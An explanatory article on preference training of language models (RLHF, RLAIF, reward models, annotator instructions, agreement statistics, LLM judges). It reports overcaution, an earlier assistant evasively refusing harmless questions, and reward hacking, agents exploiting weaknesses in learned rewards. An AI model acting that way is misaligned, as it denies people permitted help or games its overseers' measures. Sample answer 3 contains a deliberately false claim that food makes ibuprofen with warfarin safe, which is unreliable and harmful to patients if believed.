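# Aligning language models by reinforcement learning from human and machine preference labels

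## What preference training is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A separate model learns from those judgements to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies some or all of the judgements, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. "Preference training" covers both methods. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and other developers of leading language models have since adopted versions of it.

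The method exists because good answers to ordinary questions are hard to specify in advance. Take a user who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner warfarin. As a rule it is not: the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and nobody on warfarin should start ibuprofen without medical advice. Suppose a model produces these three answers:

- Answer 1 is a vague refusal. It amounts to "I can't give medical advice, and everyone is different."
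- Answer 2 is two sentences long. It contains a correct warning about bleeding and advice to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first.
- Answer 3 fills a page. It has headings, a confident account of how each drug works, a mention of bleeding, and an assurance that a normal dose is fine with food. The assurance is false. Food may spare the user an upset stomach, but the bleeding risk remains.

A pharmacist would pick answer 2 in seconds, but it is much harder to write a rule that picks it and also works for every other question a user might ask.

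### How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

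If an answer had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model would produce it 18% of the time. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so any exact wording is very unlikely. In practice, the probabilities that matter are those of kinds of answer, such as refusals, short warnings and long essays. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the language model in training.

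Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. Lambert (2025) shows the difference in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through full later training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and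 safely.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Someone writes good answers to a set of prompts, and training continues as before, but on predicting the tokens of those answers. This quickly teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Most preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*, to measure later changes against.

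Imitation has weaknesses, though. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that its objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Suppose the demonstration for the warfarin question contains the phrase "raises the risk of bleeding". The training loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to "raises", so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "increases" or "lowers". The objective also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including careless ones. And during training the model always continues a person's text, while in use it continues its own, including any mistakes.

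Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that good demonstrations are expensive, that a fixed set of them does not keep up with changing preferences, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. Demonstrations also provide no negative signal, since nothing in a set of good answers marks answer 3 as something to avoid.

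Hand-written scoring rules can reward outputs that people don't want. In summarisation, the ROUGE rule scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries better when the training target was a learned model of human preferences than when it was ROUGE. For the warfarin question, a rule that gives points for mentioning bleeding would reward answer 3 as well as answer 2, and a penalty for length would hurt thorough, correct answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) raised the same concern in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* about a robot that scrambles eggs, where a simple reward computed from its sensors will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted.

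Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for people and models alike, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions of the field. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, though only in some domains. But comparing answers doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Someone who knows nothing about warfarin can still see that answer 1 is useless, but may well choose answer 3 over answer 2.

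### The four steps

For each prompt in a set, the developer first samples two or more answers from the current model, as with the three answers above.

An annotator, who may be a person or a model, then says which answer is better. A *preference pair* records this judgement as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a public dataset, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers it. The pair does not record why. The chosen answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more polite, and a model trained on the pair could learn to favour any of these qualities. Annotators should prefer Answer 2 to both of the other warfarin answers, but their choice between a useless refusal and a page with one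 dangerous sentence depends on what they think the label is for.

In the third step, the developer trains a *reward model* on the pairs. This is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, the *reward*, for any prompt and answer. Training raises the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding five to every score would change no comparison. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply, and the trained reward model can provide them because it can score answers that nobody has looked at.

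The last step trains the policy. The policy answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues say this penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are meaningful. Developers can then sample from the improved policy, collect new labels and repeat the process.

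The loop can only strengthen answers that the model already produces when sampled. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that success depends on whether the starting model already gives the wanted behaviour enough probability. They studied automatically checkable rewards in a simplified setting, but the same reasoning applies to preference training. Training can reinforce something like answer 2 if the model gives it once in ten tries, but not if the model practically never gives it, because the reward model then has no such answer to score. This is a good reason to do SFT first.

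### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. One network learned a reward from these choices while another learned to act on it. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious hand-written reward, from about 900 pieces of feedback (DeepMind, 2017). The experiments also revealed a lasting problem, which is that the agent could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward unless people kept comparing clips during training.

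Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with a larger and more careful study of summaries of Reddit posts. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred their preference-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Some of this advantage came from length, since the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between preference training and supervised training.

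In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from one task to whatever users typed, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a reward model on hired labellers' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The 71% figure is the fairer comparison, because part of GPT-3's disadvantage without examples was that it had not been shown the format. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT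 with the same methods, apart from small differences in data collection.

An earlier Anthropic assistant trained on human feedback often refused controversial questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Answer 1 shows this habit on a harmless question. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, based on roughly ten written principles. They called this RL from AI feedback (RLAIF). They kept human labels for helpfulness, so the system that introduced RLAIF was a hybrid. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels, although they had been instructed to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which must have helped.

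In 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO) simplified the method by training the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Open-model developers widely adopted it over the next year.

### Preference training in 2026

In 2022 RLHF was the central part of a model's training after pretraining. Lambert now describes it as one component among several. The biggest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses the same loop but replaces the learned reward with a check on whether the answer is correct. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract its final answer and give a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For a programming task, the check can be a set of unit tests. This kind of training drove the rise of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

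A checkable reward measures whether an answer passed, while a learned reward predicts what an annotator would have preferred. The learned reward can overrate some answers, and training will then make the model produce more of them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. The warfarin question has no such outcome, since a program could search for the word "bleeding", but answer 3 would pass that test.

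Rubrics fall between these. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by a model for one particular prompt. A *judge*, a language model prompted to assess answers, marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. A rubric for the warfarin question might give five points for a clear warning about bleeding and two for advice to consult a pharmacist, and deduct points for any claim that food makes the combination safe. Answer 3 would then score poorly, provided the rubric's writer had anticipated the error. If the rubric had only a general criterion for accuracy, the score would depend on whether the judge could detect the error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies this strong dependence on the verifier's quality as the drawback of using rubrics for open-ended tasks.

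Developers combine these rewards in different ways. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then a short run on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 reversed this emphasis, with a large early run on reasoning problems and preference reward models added in the final stage. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distil them into one. Lambert notes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, which he thinks mainly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure.

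It is difficult for outsiders to establish how much each kind of reward contributed to any one commercial model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The GLM-5 team, for instance, lists creativity and consistency over long dialogues among its criteria for chat and role-play. According to the survey, such practices are often only partially documented.

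## What annotators are asked to judge and how people's comparisons are collected

Before anyone can label a pair, the developer has to decide what makes one answer better than another. If the only instruction is "Pick the better one," annotators won't know whether to prefer the useless warfarin refusal or the dangerous page.

### Three goals in terms an annotator can use

*Safety* means avoiding foreseeable harm without refusing needlessly. Answer 3 fails because a patient who trusts it could bleed. Answer 1 also fails because it withholds a warning about a drug interaction that would harm nobody, and a patient who doesn't get the warning may guess.

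*Accuracy* means making true statements and being honest about any uncertainty. For example, "The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding" is accurate, but "You will bleed" overstates the risk. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty, because measuring honesty would have required comparing the model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to read. Similarly, annotators can check a claim about warfarin against a drug reference, but they can't check whether the model believed it.

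*Consistency* means giving substantively the same answer when the user rewords the question, repeats it, pushes back without offering new information, or asks about a relevantly similar case. A model that warns about ibuprofen should also warn about naproxen, a related painkiller with the same problem. Consistency is worth little by itself because a model can be consistently wrong, for example by always saying the combination is fine if taken with food.

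A single comparison usually can't reveal inconsistency. Suppose the policy gives answer 2 to the original question but answer 3 to "Can I have Advil with my Coumadin?", which is the same question with brand names. One annotator compares answers 2 and 3 under the first wording and picks answer 2. Another compares two versions of answer 3 under the second wording and picks the less bad one. Both labels are correct, but neither shows that one patient got a warning and the other got reassurance. To catch this, the developer has to group related prompts and have someone read the answers together. A single comparison can reveal inconsistency under pushback if the annotator can see the earlier turns of the conversation, for example when the model drops its warning after the user says "Are you sure? My brother takes both."

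Safety and helpfulness can also favor different answers in the same comparison. Between answers 1 and 3, an annotator told to put helpfulness first may well choose the page, which at least addresses the question and mentions bleeding, while one told to put avoiding harm first will choose the refusal. Neither choice is a mistake, so the developer's instructions have to determine which label goes into the dataset.

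### Turning goals into instructions

OpenAI's guide for InstructGPT is still a popular template for annotator instructions. The published excerpt defines helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but not consistency. A helpful output follows the user's intention, answers the question they meant to ask, and doesn't ramble. A truthful output contains accurate information and corrects false premises. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm, which includes not giving bad real-world advice.

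When these criteria conflict, the guide usually places truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Annotators should prefer the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. Answer 1 therefore ranks above answer 3, because the question is medical and the error is serious.

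But this guide was for the final evaluations. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness above the other two criteria, because doing otherwise would have required difficult decisions about refusals, which they left for later work. The same project could therefore have called for opposite labels for answers 1 and 3 at different stages. Anyone reusing a preference dataset should find out which instructions its annotators had.

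OpenAI initially asked annotators to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it didn't need a rule for conflicts between them. In one task in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers sought help from a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response. The researchers mostly left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined, but they told workers that lying isn't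 helpful.

The two datasets made it possible to measure the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained mainly to predict one kind of preference did much worse than chance on the other. For example, when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the most helpful response is often the most harmful one, so a model of helpfulness systematically picks the wrong answer. Training on a mixture of both datasets largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better.

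Bai and colleagues pointed out a drawback of their own red-teaming design. Each conversation continued from the response the worker had picked, so red-teaming conversations got steadily worse. This made the data useful for exploring bad behaviour but poor for teaching good behaviour. They advised others to have workers choose the better response and continue from there.

The current example of written goals is OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance under five values, because models increasingly meet situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

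- *Faithfulness to human intent*, the foundation, is understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. It includes a chain of command for conflicting instructions.
- *Harm minimisation* is respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
- *Honesty and transparency* is being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.
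- *Human agency* is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- *Care* is attending to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant norms, and doing work people can rely on.

Answer 2 does well on all five values, and answer 3 fails at least on harm and honesty. The values don't settle whether answer 1 is better than answer 3 without further guidance, and annotators need help with pairs like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a related complaint that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. Similarly, an example adds very little to any labelling guide if every annotator would have labelled it correctly without the guide.

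### Whose judgement a label records

Instructions describe what annotators should look for but often don't specify whose standard to apply. An annotator deciding whether a blunt warning is "harmless" could go by the company's policy, the facts as they understand them, what most people would think, or their own view. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make this choice explicit and distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

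In the first role, *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to review. A designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. In the second, *evidence*, annotators know something the designers don't, such as how warfarin interacts with painkillers or what a community finds offensive. Overruling them without a reason would be irrational. In the third, *authority*, annotators have standing to decide, as a jury does. Their verdict counts because of whom they represent, even when there is no correct answer.

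These roles lead to different ways of running the work, as this table based on Coyne shows:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels, and with each other | A single verdict; dissent is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Compare annotators with each other | Usually a single verdict |
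| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither comparison is suitable | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The entries on checking are the most likely to change what a developer does. High agreement is a good sign if annotators are applying one standard. But if they were chosen to represent a divided public, the developer should expect disagreement, and removing people who disagree would discard the information the developer hired them to provide.

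Condorcet's jury theorem is the basis for taking a majority vote on factual questions. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. But when each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote lowers accuracy. If a polished paragraph like answer 3 fools most people, so that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. Adding more non-experts makes the label less reliable, so the developer needs a pharmacist to judge the answer.

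Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and three of the four hiring criteria fit that role. OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. It measured how well candidates agreed with researchers on flagging sensitive text and on ranking outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each, and scored their written answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. The fourth criterion, candidates' own assessment of which groups' sensitive topics they could recognise, fits the evidence role better, and Coyne treats it as a minor case of conflict within a pipeline.

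Coyne's main evidence is Anthropic's project. Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data.

An instruction such as "ensure that the outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless" doesn't specify which role annotators have. They may choose different roles, which would mix several standards in the dataset. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement reported in the literature. The theory is hard to test from published data, and annotators' satisfaction with their instructions wouldn't reveal the problem. All 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey agreed that their instructions were clear, but labellers still disagreed on about a quarter of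 comparisons.

A more serious problem arises when a developer says annotators have one role but gives them another. A company that says its model reflects the public's values, but drops annotators who disagree with its staff, gives the impression that it has handed over responsibility for the model's values when it has kept it.

Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a role for each. For the warfarin question, pharmacists could judge whether the medical claims are true, as evidence. Trained annotators could apply the designers' policy on when to refuse, as extension. A representative sample of users might decide how blunt a warning should be, since that is a matter of taste and values. This costs more than asking one pool of workers one question, and someone still has to combine the parts into a single label, though that decision is now visible.

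### Choosing the prompts and the answers

The most detailed public accounts of how human preference data is collected are from 2022. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The choice of prompts determines what the labels can teach. Labellers wrote the prompts for OpenAI's earliest InstructGPT models because few customers were sending the instruction-like prompts that were needed. Later prompts came mostly from customers who used those early models in a web interface, where a notice said that OpenAI could train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each user, and stripped personal information from the training prompts. They also kept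 each user's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, because a model could otherwise score higher on the test by having trained on the same customer's requests.

About 46% of the resulting prompts asked for text generation, and only 12% were open questions like the warfarin one. Over 96% of the data was English. A reward model trained on it would have had few medical questions to learn from and almost nothing in languages such as Tagalog, although 22% of the surveyed labellers were Filipino.

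The labellers also had to guess what customers had wanted, and they skipped prompts that were very unclear. Anthropic's workers knew what they wanted because they wrote their own prompts. But someone who asks a leading question and then grades the replies may reward agreement. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether different people should write the prompts and judge the replies to avoid this.

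Next, the developer samples answers to compare. Ideally these are *on-policy data*, which in preference training means answers from the model in training or a close predecessor. Models differ in their habits and mistakes, so labels are most useful when they compare answers the current policy is likely to give. For example, if the policy has stopped giving vague refusals like answer 1 and now writes confident pages like answer 3, another thousand labels against answer 1 will do little to fix answers like 3.

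Bai and colleagues put this into practice in three rounds, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters:

1. A model that had learned to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless prompt produced the first answers. Workers made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones.
2. The same model then generated several answers at a time, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first round chose which to show. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming ones.
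3. RLHF-trained models supplied the answers for the last 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness. The researchers retrained these models about once a week for five weeks.

Crowdworkers preferred models trained with the third round of data. More data and more practised workers could explain some of that preference. The researchers therefore ran another comparison that held the amount of data and the training settings fixed, and they concluded that fresh answers had helped. The effect of the workers is harder to rule out, because the pool changed during the project and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved.

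With many answers available, the developer also has to decide which ones to pair. Random pairing is standard but often wasteful, because the developer learns almost nothing from a label when one answer is obviously better. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, measure a pair's usefulness as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the first answer wins. A pair scores 0.25 if either answer is equally likely to win, but only 0.09 if one has a 90% chance. They ranked 100 simulated items with a tournament that favoured close pairs and updated its estimates after each round. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the ranking that the tournament produced with fewer than 2,500.

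That is a large saving, but the experiment was a simulation without human annotators. People find close pairs slow and tiring to judge, and may decide them by an irrelevant feature. The simulation also ranked a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. The result is a good reason to try adaptive pairing on a small batch, but it doesn't show how much a real project would save.

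### Recording the judgement

Annotators can rank answers against each other or rate each one separately. Common practice is to train on rankings. One annotator may give an answer 4 out of 5 where another gives it 3, while "answer 2 is better than answer 3" means the same from both. Lambert describes one way to turn ratings into pairs, taking the highest-rated answer to a prompt as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected.

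A ranking records which answers are better than others, but not how good any of them is. If both answers in a pair are false, the chosen one is still false, and a rating can record that. InstructGPT's labellers scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about its content, and then ranked all the outputs for the prompt.

Annotators ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which made efficient use of their reading time. A ranking of *K* outputs contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Those 36 pairs provide less information than 36 separate judgements because they share a prompt, a set of outputs and the annotator's mood at the time.

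When annotators see only two answers, they usually rate them on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point one in Anthropic's early interface, has no middle, so annotators must choose a side. This gets a usable label from every pair, but when the two answers are equally good, the label is random or reflects something trivial, such as which answer came first. Allowing ties lets a careless annotator pick "tie" instead of comparing the answers.

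Both companies discarded doubtful comparisons. OpenAI encouraged workers to mark outputs of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties before training. Anthropic had workers record how strong each preference was, but used this only to decide which comparisons to keep. It dropped those with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

In Anthropic's interface, workers compared two responses at every turn of a conversation and continued with the one they chose, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Each turn can serve as a separate training example, with the conversation so far as its prompt. These examples overlap heavily, and Lambert warns that developers have to split long conversations into examples carefully to avoid biasing the data. But unlike single-turn data, this format lets annotators judge how a model handles pushback.

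### Batches and quality checks

Most developers buy labels from a data company. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a small contract costing around $500,000. The developer spends the first weeks on calibration, reading the labels and revising instructions that proved ambiguous, and often throws away much of this early data. By week four or five, the new labels should be visibly improving the model.

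On-policy collection makes the schedule tight. Each week's answers should come from a model trained on the previous weeks' labels, so the team needs a working training pipeline before the first delivery. Without one, the team has to keep paying for comparisons between answers from a model it no longer trusts. It may not be able to postpone the work, since vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead.

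Quality checks start with recruitment and continue during the work. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Developers can also mix in *golden questions*, for which they already know the right label, or show an annotator the same pair twice to see whether they give the same judgment. A golden question based on answers 2 and 3 would catch annotators who prefer a long, confident answer without checking its claim about food. Such checks matter because annotators seldom verify facts unless required to. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which they could have checked with one click.

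Ordinary users are a cheaper source of labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and the user knows what the question meant. But users have no reason to take care, and the company can't slip golden questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one of which is known to be stronger. Suppose attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, and a given user's attentiveness is η, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. Then the user picks the stronger model with probability

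$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated η of 0.5. The developer can estimate each user's η from their history and keep only the labels from attentive users.

μ has to be estimated from other data, because the formula can't separate it from η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive where μ is 0.6, or mostly careless where μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen samples to estimate μ. In their main analysis, they also assume that μ is the same for all users. This is the weak point, because the filter can't distinguish a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style from a careless one, and would remove both.

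### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, whose work was not used for training. Labellers in this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening raised agreement. In the earlier summarisation work, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor.

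Raw percentages flatter annotators, because some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators choose between a first and a second answer, and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance, they both pick the first in 25% of cases and both pick the second in another 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46, which is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26.

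The correction matters even more for safety flags, where one label is much more common. If two annotators each mark 90% of answers as safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, slightly lower than for the preference labels with 73% agreement.

### Telling error from a difference in values

Annotator error and real differences of opinion can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose every pair has a correct label, and each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on about 73% of pairs, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. They will also agree about 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but, on each pair, 84% of people hold one view and 16% hold the other. The developer should collect more labels and take the majority in the first case, but in the second the majority label overrules about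 one person in six without recording their disagreement.

Having annotators label the same comparisons again helps to separate random slips from differences in values. If slips cause the disagreement, people will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, whereas if values cause it, they will give the same verdict a week later. A stable verdict can still be wrong, because an annotator who knows nothing about warfarin may choose answer 3 both times. So the developer should first ask whether a reference source could settle the question. Such a source could settle whether food makes the combination safe, but not how much detail a frightened patient wants.

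Testing whether disagreement follows group lines requires knowing who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues ran a limited test. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the models had learned something shared across the pool, but the pool was narrow. Three quarters of the 19 labellers who answered the demographic survey were under 35, none was over 64, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

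PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, covers far more kinds of people, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It links each person's ratings of answers from 21 models to a survey of their background and what they wanted from a language model. An analyst can therefore check whether, for example, older and younger participants rate cautious answers differently. But participants wrote their own prompts, so the groups differ in what they asked as well as in which answers they preferred.

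A cleaner design has people from different groups label the same pairs. Suppose annotators compare answer 2 with a longer version that also explains what to do if bleeding starts. The short version is preferred by 80% of the younger group but only 30% of the older group, and nearly everyone gives the same verdict a week later. Two younger annotators would agree 68% of the time and two older ones 58%, but a younger and an older annotator would agree only 38% of the time, less often than if they had both chosen at random. If the groups are the same size, the short version wins with 55% of the vote. A single binary label would record only that it won, and the policy would learn to leave out advice that most older patients wanted.

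The developer could keep the 55% as a soft label, which at least records that the question was close. It could also give more weight to the people an answer affects most, an option Ouyang and colleagues raise for text that affects a minority group. They also suggest training models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. That would suit the length of a warfarin warning, where each patient can have the version they prefer. It would help less when one group's preferred answer affects people outside the group, because the developer would still have to decide whose preference counts.

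## How a model labels preference pairs

A language model can replace a human annotator by reading a prompt with two answers and picking the better one. Both need written instructions, and both will have trouble choosing if the instructions don't say whether avoiding harm outranks being helpful. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

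Human and machine labels also differ in their errors. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about RLAIF that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. A tired annotator may mislabel one pair and get the next one right. A judge model biased toward long answers will favour them throughout the dataset, and collecting more labels from the same model won't average out the bias.

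### The basic recipe

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model, as the judge. Their method has five steps.

1. **Write the instructions.** The judge's prompt opens with a description of the task and, optionally, a few worked examples. Then come the user's question, the two answers and a closing cue such as "Preferred Response=". For the warfarin question, the description might tell the judge that a false claim which could injure the reader outweighs any amount of clarity or detail.
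2. **Ask for reasoning first.** A request to compare the answers and explain which is better temporarily replaces the closing cue. The judge writes its explanation, and the developer's code adds this to the prompt and puts the cue back.
3. **Read the probabilities of "1" and "2".** The code doesn't need the judge to write out a verdict. It looks up how probable each of the two tokens is as the next one and rescales the pair to sum to 1:

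$$p = \frac{P(\text{"1"})}{P(\text{"1"}) + P(\text{"2"})}$$

   If "1" has probability 0.63 and "2" has 0.27, with the rest spread over other tokens, *p* is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70.

4. **Swap the answers and repeat.** Judges often favour a position, so the second run shows the same answers in the opposite order.
5. **Average the two results for the same answer.**

Suppose the judge compares answer 2, the short correct warning, with answer 3, the page with the false assurance about food:

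| Order | Share for "1" | Share for "2" | Preference for answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 3 first | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Answer 2 first | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The soft label is (0.70 + 0.55)/2, or 0.625 in favour of answer 3. An easy bug is to average the column for "1", which mixes up the two answers and gives 0.575. A reward model can train on the soft label directly, or the developer can round it to a plain verdict with answer 3 as the chosen answer.

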